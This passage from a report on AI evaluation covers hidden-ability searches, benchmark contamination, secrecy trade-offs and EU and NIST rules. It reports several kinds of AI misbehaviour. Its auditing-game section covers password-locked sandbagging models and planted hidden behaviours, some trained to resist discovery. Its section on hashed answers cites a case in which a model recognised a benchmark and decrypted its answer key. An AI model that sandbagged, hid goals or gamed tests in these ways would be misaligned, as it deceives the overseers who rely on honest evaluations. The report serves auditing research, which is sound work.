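In its experiments, models typically expressed only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, and counting the unexpressed part could change the ranking of models considerably. A model that repeats a few theorems may have more knowledge in total than one that lists more theorems but has few left to list.

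KnowSum avoids one problem with ACD's novelty rate, because its samples come from the model being tested. But it works best for things that a model can list and a tester can count. A model may name a theorem that it can't prove or use, and it may be able to decode a bifid message but never mention the cipher when asked what it can do. KnowSum also estimates how many theorems are unseen without identifying them, so the tester still doesn't know which ones to test.

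### Comparing the suite with concepts inside the model

A tester with access to a model's internals can look for gaps without relying on a scientist model's ideas. This method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to rebuild the model's activations using only a few features at a time from a much larger set. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept, such as legal language or negative numbers.

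The tester runs the questions through the model and records which concepts become active on each. If a concept the suite should cover rarely becomes active, that suggests a gap in the suite. If a concept is often active but the model usually fails those questions, the gap is probably in the model.

Researchers have tried this method on five openly available models and more than a dozen benchmarks. It found weaknesses that others had already documented, including some related to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), without being given examples of known problems. The researchers also reported new weaknesses and core concepts missing from benchmarks that should have covered them.

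Recovering known weaknesses is a useful test of the method, but it is weaker evidence that the method can find unknown strengths. A model can have a concept without the related ability. For example, it may recognise a chess game without being able to play one. A suite may also cover every concept an ability uses without testing the ability itself. Bifid cipher problems involve letters, grids and pairs of numbers, and other puzzles could activate all three concepts without including a bifid message. The set of concepts is also incomplete, because it depends on the autoencoder's size and training text.

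The method's list comes from the model under test, so the method still adds something to a comparison with Wikipedia. A tester could prompt the scientist model with the neglected concepts and have it write tasks around them.

### Blind tests with known answers

Researchers can measure recall directly by hiding something in a model and seeing whether other people find it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did this with ten models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Most of the team worked at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and others were at Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research organisation.

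A red team of three or four people prepared the models. The team made some of them sandbaggers by password-locking them on certain tests. The others were harmless models with no hidden abilities, though they could have odd habits that might look suspicious, such as switching languages. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. A harmless model could score at most five points lower than the model it came from.

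A blue team of similar size then tried to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had trained the models. To win outright, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each harmless model was. It also had to give understandable evidence for its accusations.

| | Trial game | Final game, first phase | Final game, second phase |
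|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 simple ones | 5 harder ones | The same 5 |
| Main methods | Reading transcripts, prompting | Also measuring activations | Further training |
| Time allowed | 40 person-hours | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Result | Missed one sandbagger | 1 of 5 correct | 2 of 5 correct |

In the first phase of the final game, the blue team flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three harmless models, so its recall was 50% and three of its four accusations were wrong. Accusing all five models would have been more accurate, with two of five accusations correct. The harmless models had odd habits that made their transcripts and prompting results look suspicious, which misled the team. Probes, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception, correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms.

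Further training worked better. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the sandbaggers' full performance, which helped the blue team identify the sandbagger it had missed. But the same training sometimes also improved harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less in a search for hidden abilities, where the tester mainly wants to know what the model can do rather than why it failed at first.

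However, the example had to come from the right task. Training on tests where the models were not sandbagging did not bring out their hidden performance on the others. In earlier experiments with smaller password-locked models, training in one area often restored performance in others. The red team in the auditing game was trying to defeat such methods, which may explain the difference. If an ability responds only to training on its own kind of task, the search must include that kind of task to find it.

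Taylor and colleagues don't claim to have measured a detection rate, since their study had only ten models and one blue team. Finding one of two sandbaggers is compatible with a true recall of anything from about 1% to 99%. The results also may not extend to other models or tasks, because both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same base model and all the tests had clear right answers. Models that a red team deliberately trained to sandbag may be harder to detect than ones that start sandbagging by accident, but password locks may be easier to undo with training than other causes of sandbagging.

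The game also skipped the part of an ACD-style search that is hardest to measure, which is inventing the tests. The blue team received the tests along with the models' scores, and had to decide which low scores were misleading. In terms of the earlier formula, the game examines whether a model shows an ability once someone has proposed the right task, but it doesn't estimate how often a search would propose that task.

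#### A larger collection of planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 more language models to search, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked directly. An investigator agent, itself an AI system, tries to find out what is hidden in each model, using whatever tools the researchers give it.

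The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. This is encouraging for generated suites, which rely on the same idea. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and further training to resist discovery made auditing harder still. Recall measured on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore not apply to another.

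The 56 models also provide less information than 56 unrelated cases would, because each behaviour appears in about four of them. Behaviours are probably easier to come across than abilities. A model with a political loyalty may reveal it in many conversations about politics, while a model that can decode messages in the bifid cipher will show this only when someone gives it one.

#### What a test of a generated search would need

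The main published checks of ACD and ACE test task quality and, for ACE, how much of an outside list it covers, but they don't measure recall in this way. AuditBench comes closer to a recall test, but it targets behaviours, and its investigator can adapt to what it finds, whereas a suite is a fixed set of tasks.

To test a search like ACD, researchers could train copies of a model to do things the original can't, such as translate an obscure language or play an unusual board game. A separate team would then run the search on these copies and on unaltered ones, with its normal budget and no hints. Recall would be the share of the planted abilities that the team reported. Any differences it reported between the unaltered copies and the original would be false alarms.

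Such a test would need many different abilities to give a precise answer. If the search found 50 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 60%, but if it found five out of ten, the interval would run from about 19% to 81%. The team should also record whether the search proposed a suitable task for each missed ability. If it did, better elicitation or scoring might help. If it didn't, the search needs a different scientist model or prompt.

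The choice of planted abilities would strongly affect the measured recall. Translation is an obvious ability to test, so a search would probably find a planted language sooner than a planted skill outside any familiar category. The researchers can only plant abilities they have thought of, and a scientist model trained on human writing is likely to test for many of the same ones. The measured recall would therefore probably be higher than the search's recall for abilities that nobody has imagined.

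## What should be published and what should be withheld

A team that has finished a search can separately release the questions, the reference answers, the scoring code, the generator that made the tasks, the subject model's responses and a summary of the findings.

| Part | What publication gives | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Providers can test their own models, regulators can see what a score covers, and researchers can look for faults and gaps | Future models may train on them |
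| Reference answers | Researchers can find the wrong ones, which gives providers and regulators more accurate scores | Models may memorise them, and on a dangerous topic they are instructions |
| Scoring code | Providers and regulators can repeat the scoring, and researchers can show where it accepts bad answers | Developers can train a model to pass the code, loopholes included |
| Generator | Providers can test each new version on fresh tasks, regulators can order a retest, and researchers can adapt it to other subjects | It produces unlimited practice material |
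| Subject's responses | Researchers and regulators can check a claimed success without access to the model, and providers can see what their model did | Correct responses give away the answers, and the prompts show how to bring out the ability |
| Summary of findings | Providers know what to fix, regulators know what to ask about, and researchers know what to study | Misusers learn which model to try, and for what |

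Withholding one part of a benchmark achieves little if another published part reveals it. In the arithmetic family from ACD's main run, the scoring function calculates the correct answer, so anyone with the question and the code can get the answer. Correct responses also reveal answers, but a tester can avoid this problem by publishing responses only to questions that are already public. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announces the release of 342 step-by-step records of people playing 25 public puzzle games, while the games used for official scores stay private.

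A team can also share different information with different people. For example, the provider might get every transcript, while the public gets the topic, the number of tasks and the score.

### How a public test loses its value

Contamination starts when someone posts benchmark questions online and others copy and discuss them. A developer's software then collects those pages as training data, and the next model learns some of the answers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to leak than hard ones, because specialists write the hard ones and fewer people share them. This leaves mostly hard questions that can still distinguish between models.

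The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would no longer report scores on the benchmark.

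OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or about 16% of the full set. In one case the tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned.

Faults like this can expose contamination, because a model that supplies an unmentioned name has probably seen the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, it recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced a parameter that the tests needed but the description did not clearly ask for. Those 31 problems are about 6% of the set, and the best published score had risen by six percentage points in the previous six months. Memory on this scale could therefore add as much to a score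 as half a year of reported progress.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had access to the official fix and the tests, and it had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce what it had memorized. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models reproduced details of some problems or fixes.

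The published examples are not equally convincing. Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the exact code change from only a problem's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 recited a comment from the code word for word, but the official fix deleted that comment, so it came from the old code that every tested model is given. GPT-5.2 received a hint from the description that nearly gives away the fix. OpenAI does not estimate what share of the 500 problems each model had seen, so nobody can subtract the effect of that exposure from a score.

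Keeping the benchmark secret would not have prevented all of this, because the problems and their fixes were on public websites before anyone collected them. A generated suite usually starts with questions that are not online, so its makers have more to lose by publishing.

Developers can also raise their score on a test without copying any of its questions, by training on similar material, adjusting prompts, or submitting many versions of a model and announcing only the best. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a finding that providers privately tried up to 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, before releasing one. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score by about 2 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. Submitting many versions raises the best score on secret questions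 too, so a tester who hides the questions also has to limit the number of attempts.

Publishing a benchmark suite can create the ability it was built to search for. If developers train on a published set of bifid cipher problems, their next models may be able to decode the cipher because of the suite. The score would still show whether a model can decode it, but would no longer show what models pick up without anyone meaning to teach them.

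### What a suite can give to a misuser

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, points out that an ordinary benchmark on bioterrorism, with its answers, would be a public reference guide to the subject. Removing the answers helps, but the questions still show what experts consider worth knowing, the findings show which model knows it, and the prompts show how to get the model to answer.

Scoring code can be as useful as the answers to someone who wants to misuse a model. Even if the model rarely succeeds, they could use the code to identify its correct answers. They could also use the scores as rewards to train a model to succeed more often.

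How much a published test item helps a misuser depends on what they could already find. A question whose answer is in every textbook gives away almost nothing, but a tested prompt for a dangerous skill that nobody knew a model had could save them a lot of work. Delaying publication helps if the provider runs the model on its own computers and can fix it in the meantime. If people have already downloaded the model, the provider can't fix their copies, so a delay only postpones the problem.

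### What secrecy costs

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Later in 2026 it also audited SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Software first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Some tasks had tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. In a search for hidden abilities, it would produce false discoveries.

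The reviewers needed the instructions, tests, reference solutions and models' attempts to find the faults. An outsider with only the scores would have seen the best models rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, with no sign that many tasks were faulty. The audit also shows that openness doesn't guarantee quick correction, since OpenAI had recommended the benchmark before finding the faults.

Uncorrected errors in a benchmark can hide differences between models as well as lower their scores. Cruz and Aji describe a corrected version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the original, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model made the same number of mistakes. On the corrected version, the Llama model made eight times as many as Claude.

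Secrecy also prevents other researchers from repeating a surprising result or checking whether tasks labelled "spatial reasoning" require any. The few people who hold the questions gain an advantage. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, worry about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank those developers' models with private tests. Such a company could favour its customers without leaking any questions, because the people who write the training answers may also judge the models, and they will tend to prefer answers in their own style.

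They simulated this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of human judges. They trained one copy of a small Mistral model on 10,000 answers by GPT-4o and another on answers by Claude, then had each judge compare the two copies on 805 new requests. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 407 times to 396, and Claude preferred the one trained on its answers 489 times to 314.

Bansal and Maini report a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from the same difference of 93 votes, divided by different totals. As one would expect, each judge clearly favors its own copy more than the other judge does. The experiment can't show whether both are biased or only one, since nobody knows which copy was better.

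### Five compromises

| Arrangement | How it works | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public examples with a private test set (ARC Prize) | Developers see the kind of task but not the ones that count | Practice on the public tasks can raise private scores, and testing a commercial model exposes the private tasks to its provider |
| Blind testing by a public body (NIST's AITE) | A neutral organisation runs the models and publishes the scores | Outsiders can't check the questions, and participation is voluntary |
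| Encrypted or hashed answers | Everyone sees the questions, but the answers are unreadable | Keys can leak, and people can guess short answers |
| Regular replacement | New questions appear before the old ones have spread far | Each version costs money and may differ in difficulty |
| Public generator with secret random seeds | Everyone can inspect how the tasks arise, but not which ones will appear | Developers can train on unlimited similar tasks |

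#### Private sets and blind tests

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles in which the solver works out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs it, keeps a "semi-private" set of puzzles for testing commercial models and a private set for competitions. The semi-private puzzles pass through the model providers' computers, so ARC Prize requires the providers to agree not to retain them. It acknowledges that some may still leak over time, and therefore releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies, but it lists its donors and gives sponsors no access to the hidden puzzles.

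To detect leaks, ARC Prize compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have become too familiar. This sign is ambiguous because the gap also narrows when a model gets close to full marks on both.

A private set can lose value even if nothing leaks. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue that models can overfit to private tasks that are too similar to public ones, and that this was happening with the first two versions of ARC-AGI. The models received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, but in its reasoning Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses. This strongly suggests that its training data contained many ARC puzzles, though Chollet and colleagues couldn't measure how much that helped.

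In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which separates the people who hold the questions from the people who build the models. Owners of unpublished data supply a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The road map by NIST (2026) describes three initial tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, with results from one model. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* reports that the programme is voluntary and that the first evaluations would begin in August.

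NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. AITE also requires a defined task from the start, so it is better suited to independently confirming a reported ability than to searching for a hidden one.

#### Encrypted and hashed answers

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that encryption keeps answers out of training data only while the key stays secret. Encryption can also fail during a test. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes a model that recognised a benchmark and decrypted the answers.

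A hash function needs no key and turns a text into a string of characters. The hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The tester publishes the hash of each correct answer, and anyone can hash a model's answer and see whether the two match. In Bricman's version, several experts write questions, hash their answers and attempt each other's questions. An auditor keeps the questions on which enough experts' hashes agree, without reading the answers.

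Scoring by hash works only for answers with a single exact form, such as the standard name of a chemical, and not for essays or proofs. One wrong letter changes the whole hash, so a model that decodes 95% of a message in the bifid cipher would get no credit.

Answers must also be hard to guess, because an attacker can hash candidate answers until one matches. Bricman proposes a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. Trying all four options of a multiple-choice question would then take four minutes. Trying 10,000 chemical names would take a week on one core but less than two hours on 100, and an attacker could shorten the search by using a language model to pick the most likely names to try first.

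The holder of a secret suite can also publish a hash of the whole suite before testing begins, so that anyone can check later that nobody changed the questions. *TRUCE* (2024) proposes this so that auditors and developers can be sure they are working with the same benchmark. A matching hash does not show that the answers are correct.

Cruz and Aji propose a process modelled on school olympiads. Organisers publish the rules and a hash of the sealed tasks, developers commit to a final version of their model, and the organisers run every model with the same software. Afterwards, the organisers release the tasks and the code. The tasks would stay secret only as long as needed, but organisers would need a new set for each event.

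### Whether fresh questions solve contamination

Generated suites seem to make it easy to decide what to publish, because a tester can release the generator, keep its random seed secret, and make new questions for every test. This hides the individual answers very well for the bifid cipher, because a 5×5 grid of letters has about 1.6 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements.

Keeping the seed secret hides much less when a language model writes the questions. Lu and colleagues got similar collections of tasks when they ran ACD with different seeds. A developer with the same prompts and scientist model could therefore generate tasks similar to those in a secret suite and train on them.

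Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured what such training does. They split three benchmarks in half, wrote new versions of the questions in one half, and trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on worked solutions to them. They then tested it on the other half and on a related benchmark:

| Benchmark | Unseen half, before | Unseen half, after | Related benchmark, before | Related benchmark, after |
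|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1% | 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 46.4% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 67.0% |

The ranges cover different ways of rewriting the questions. On MuSR, training on altered versions of some questions raised the score on the other questions by about 20 percentage points, as much as training on exact copies did. The score on the related benchmark hardly changed, which suggests that the model learned the pattern of MuSR questions rather than a broader skill. But the model had scored little better than guessing on that benchmark before the training, so a small improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. On MBPP, the score on the related benchmark rose even more, so the model may really have become better at programming.

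The score on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of puzzles similar to Einstein's riddle, did not improve, and one combination of changes lowered it. This result is hard to interpret because Olmo 3's training data already contained about half of the original puzzles.

The team also tried a more realistic amount, mixing 500 altered MuSR questions into 10,000 training examples, four for each question in one half of the benchmark. Three models scored about 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained on clean data. The team had estimated that near-copies of an MBPP question occur naturally about four times in 10,000 examples. But because every question in the half used for training had near-copies, MuSR made up 5% of the training examples, which seems a lot for one narrow benchmark. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse.

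Near-copies are hard for even careful developers to remove. The team searched only 1% of the data from the main training stage, but it found at least one near-copy for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in a set from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The easier contest problems were more likely to have one, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* would predict. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the near-copies.

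Fresh questions prevent a model from reciting stored answers, but the model can still benefit from practice on similar questions. This may not matter for a narrow claim, since a model that learned the bifid cipher from a million generated examples can decode bifid messages. To support a claim about reasoning in general, the tester needs questions of a different kind, not just the same kind generated from a new seed.

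#### When the new questions are harder

A model may score lower on new questions because it had memorised the old ones or because the new ones are harder. In ArenaBencher, Liu and colleagues keep the hardest rewrites, so a drop in score after an update can't measure contamination.

Public and semi-private tasks can differ in difficulty even without such selection. ARC Prize considers the public tasks easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 but harder in ARC-AGI-3. When it verifies outside submissions, it allows the public and semi-private scores to differ by up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

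Cruz and Aji cite GSM1k, a fresh set of problems designed to resemble GSM8K. Accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new set for some models in the Phi and Mistral families. A tester can separate memory from difficulty by including models whose training ended before the old questions came out. Suppose a recent model scores 80% on an old suite and 68% on a new one, while several of these older models, similar in strength, lose 6 points on average. About half of the recent model's 12-point drop probably comes from harder questions, and the rest may come from exposure to the old ones.

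### Choosing for a particular suite

The main argument for publishing benchmarks is that they often contain errors. SWE-bench Verified still contained many faulty problems after three experts had reviewed each candidate, and humans may have reviewed only a small sample of a generated suite. If a regulator restricts a model because of a secret suite, the provider should be able to find out whether the questions were sound. A suite also becomes less secret once testers send its questions to commercial models.

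The argument for withholding a benchmark suite is that a team can always release it later but can't take it back once it is public. For most subjects, publication damages only the suite itself, and someone can write another. If the suite tests for a dangerous ability, publishing it could harm people who had no part in the decision.

Testers can measure much of what would settle the matter:

- **Errors.** Outside experts could review a sample under a confidentiality agreement. If they find many faults that the team missed, keeping the suite secret is costly.
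- **Exposure.** The team could train an open model on half of the suite, then test it on the other half and on a related benchmark, as Spiesberger and colleagues did. If only the score on the other half rises, publishing the questions would soon spoil the test.
- **Misuse.** Volunteers could attempt a harmless task of similar difficulty, some with a matching suite and some with only ordinary reference material. If the suite makes little difference, there is less reason to withhold the real one.

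For the bifid cipher, these tests would hardly be worth the effort, and the team could publish everything except a few seeds for later checks. For an ability to break into computers, the team could publish the method, the number of tasks, the error rate found by outside reviewers and a hash of the suite. The provider and a public body would get the questions and transcripts in confidence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* reports that a NIST centre is working with a non-profit on ways to test models without exposing confidential data, which could make such arrangements easier.

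## What providers and regulators need from such suites

A provider, a regulator and an outside evaluator may all receive the same suite, but each has a different decision to make. The provider decides whether to release a model, restrict it or hold it back. The regulator decides whether the model belongs to a legal class with extra duties. The outside evaluator, who may have only a few days with the model, decides what to investigate further.

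### Why one finding can't settle all three decisions

Outside evaluators can start from weak evidence, because a wrong lead wastes only some testing time. In the earlier example with 1,000 possible abilities, the first test flagged 65, of which 16 were real. A list in which about one lead in four is correct would be useful to an evaluator. To follow up on the leads, evaluators need the tasks, prompts and transcripts, and a note of what the search did not cover.

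A provider who acted on the same list would build safeguards against 49 abilities the model doesn't have. Before restricting a model, the provider needs to retest it on fresh tasks, measure its best performance under good elicitation, and check whether its safeguards hold. The provider also needs to know how much the ability adds to what people can already do with a search engine or an older model. An empty list is a poor reason to release a model, because the search may have missed something.

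Regulators who sort models into classes need scores they can compare between companies and defend if a company disputes them. ACD can't supply these because it adapts its tasks to each subject model, and reusing one model's tasks for the others would favour that model. Regulators also need a way to check what companies tell them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that without well-designed evaluations, governments may rely on selectively reported information.

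Even a real ability usually looks stronger in a search than it is. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving any task in each of 1,000 task families, and the search makes five attempts per family. By luck, the model will succeed on all five attempts in about 31 families. On new attempts, it will solve only about half the tasks in those families. A release decision or a classification therefore can't rely on the same score that drew attention to the ability.

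### What European law requires

The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" than for other general-purpose models. Under Article 51, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII that include benchmark results and how widely people use the model.

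Computation is easy to count, so benchmarks matter most for a model that falls below the computation threshold but turns out to be unusually strong.

European rules require providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. A Code of Practice published in 2025 gives the details, and providers can follow it or show another way that they comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories commit to open-ended testing for emerging properties, alongside benchmarks, simulations and other methods. This commitment is the closest the rules come to requiring a search for hidden abilities.

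According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Code also requires providers to evaluate models in ways that bring out what they can do in practice. When providers set the level of risk they will accept, they must leave a safety margin for abilities that emerge after the assessment and for tests that failed to bring out the model's best performance. They may release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

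The Code also requires providers to run lighter, automated evaluations at set points, for example after a certain amount of training, and a generated suite could be used for these. If one of these evaluations turns up something worrying, a fuller assessment follows. The Code leaves a lot to the provider's judgment, and *Global AI Governance Overview* criticises it for giving too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into working risk management.

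Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a recall. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### A proposed score for classifying models

The Act doesn't specify which benchmarks show that a model has high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggested combining several well-known benchmarks into a single score. They wrote their paper, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. It gives their opinion as outside experts and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

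The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores along which models differ most. Using the results of more than 30 models, Hobbhahn and colleagues calculated a weight for each of four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Competition mathematics | 2.30 |
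| HumanEval | Short programs | 1.98 |

The score is the weighted sum of a model's four results, each between 0 and 1, minus 5.25. The regulator would choose a reference model to set the threshold. The proposal uses GPT-4o as an example, which gives a threshold of 0.99.

Suppose a model gets 70%, 45%, 50% and 90% on the four benchmarks. Its score is 0.97, just below the threshold. With 46% instead of 45% on GPQA-diamond, it would score 1.01 and move into the stricter class. That is a difference of two correct answers out of 198. Any cut-off has borderline cases like this, so a regulator needs an exact test procedure. The proposal specifies the prompts, the settings and the number of runs.

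To save money, a provider would start with MMLU-Pro and stop if the model scored below an example cut-off of 65%. Stronger models would then take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and only those that did well enough would take the remaining tests, including expensive ones for AI agents. This is reasonable for measuring general strength, but the provider would stop testing a model with one extraordinary skill and mediocre general knowledge after the first step, and would never calculate its full score.

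The rest of the method is also unsuited to hidden abilities. The weighted sum measures what the benchmarks have in common, so an ability that none of them tests does not affect the score. Hobbhahn and colleagues also want benchmarks to be generally accepted, and suggest more than 100 citations as one possible sign of this, but a newly generated suite would not have any citations yet.

They recommend revising the benchmarks and thresholds every six months. The first list is already dated. One of the two agent tests they proposed was a subset of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has since stopped reporting, and even in 2025 they thought HumanEval might be too easy.

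A provider might also want a low score to avoid the extra duties. The proposal would forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower a score, and the regulator could use hidden questions to catch providers who do. If the regulator gets a much better result with the method the provider claims to have used, the regulator's result counts. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would see them, but this works only if companies publish the same scores they give the regulator.

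### What popular benchmarks leave untested

Providers that have to assess systemic risks need tests for them, but the best-known benchmarks contain few. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that the Code lists. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each question with every category the question tested.

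On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions tested the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. A question can have several labels, so these shares overlap. The team found 31 questions on offensive hacking and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found none on evading human oversight, self-replication and self-improvement, or automated AI research, all of which could contribute to a loss of control over AI.

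Experts classified 597 of the questions themselves to check Gemini's labels. Gemini's agreement with them, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect. Of the capability labels it assigned, 22% were wrong. The paper doesn't break these figures down by category. The sample probably contained no questions about evading oversight, so the check can't show whether Gemini would have recognised one.

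Some of the labels look doubtful. One of the six benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. Gemini labelled 1,852 of them as tests of a tendency to use abilities in harmful ways, which an exam seems unlikely to test. It also gave 1,852 the hallucination label and 1,855 the label for unreliable performance. Without this exam, the average for unreliable performance falls from 31.2% to about 23%. The hallucination figure depends heavily on a broad definition. Gemini gave that label to 88,648 of MMLU's exam questions, where any wrong answer could count as a hallucination.

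The low counts also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out programming benchmarks and SecureBio, a set of biosecurity tests that their own paper lists as used by both OpenAI and Anthropic. They acknowledge that companies also commission confidential tests. The counts therefore describe six public benchmarks, not everything developers test. The zeros for loss of control are still believable, because all six benchmarks are sets of questions with answers and include no overseer for a model to evade.

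Newer tests fill some of these gaps. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents software that sorts existing safety benchmarks under the Code's four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, hacking, weapons of mass harm and loss of control. The software runs the questions in their original form, reworded, and as tasks for agents. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with a NIST centre and kept the data private. The best of about 30 leading models answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a question's possible harmful use.

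A generated search could use the Code's list of capabilities as its starting areas, much as ACE starts from areas of mathematics. That would be enough for a search on persuasion or planning. Testing whether a model can evade oversight also requires an environment with a monitor, a task and some way for the model to hide what it is doing, which ACD's single text exchange doesn't provide.

### Guidance for people who run the tests

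In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published draft voluntary guidelines, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period ended on 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early October.

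Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the most detailed criticism, which is that the draft concentrates on how often a model succeeds and pays too little attention to reliability. It describes tests of 14 leading models in over 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability hardly improved. The comment recommends that evaluators repeat every task, reword the instructions, simulate technical faults and record how serious each failure is. It also recommends releasing transcripts, since a final score can't show that an agent charged a customer the wrong amount along the way.

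How much reliability matters depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to use a newly found ability needs it to work nearly every time. A provider checking for misuse should be concerned even if the ability works only one time in ten, because someone misusing the model can keep trying.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that test results increasingly inform certification, legal compliance and insurance. It recommends that the draft guidelines take into account readers without technical training who rely on them.

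In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, published guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft and recommends that evaluators decide why they are testing before they choose tests, because the purpose affects every later step. To compare models, they should always score answers in the same way. They don't always have to use the same prompts, since a prompt that suits one model may bring out little of what another can do. They should also record every prompt change and its effect on the results.

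The network warns in its guidance that automatic grading encourages evaluators to test things a machine can grade easily, even when they care about something else. This warning applies directly to ACD and ACE. The network therefore recommends checking automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample. But the guidance covers only existing tests. It doesn't cover how to build new ones or interpret results, which are the hardest parts of a search for hidden abilities.

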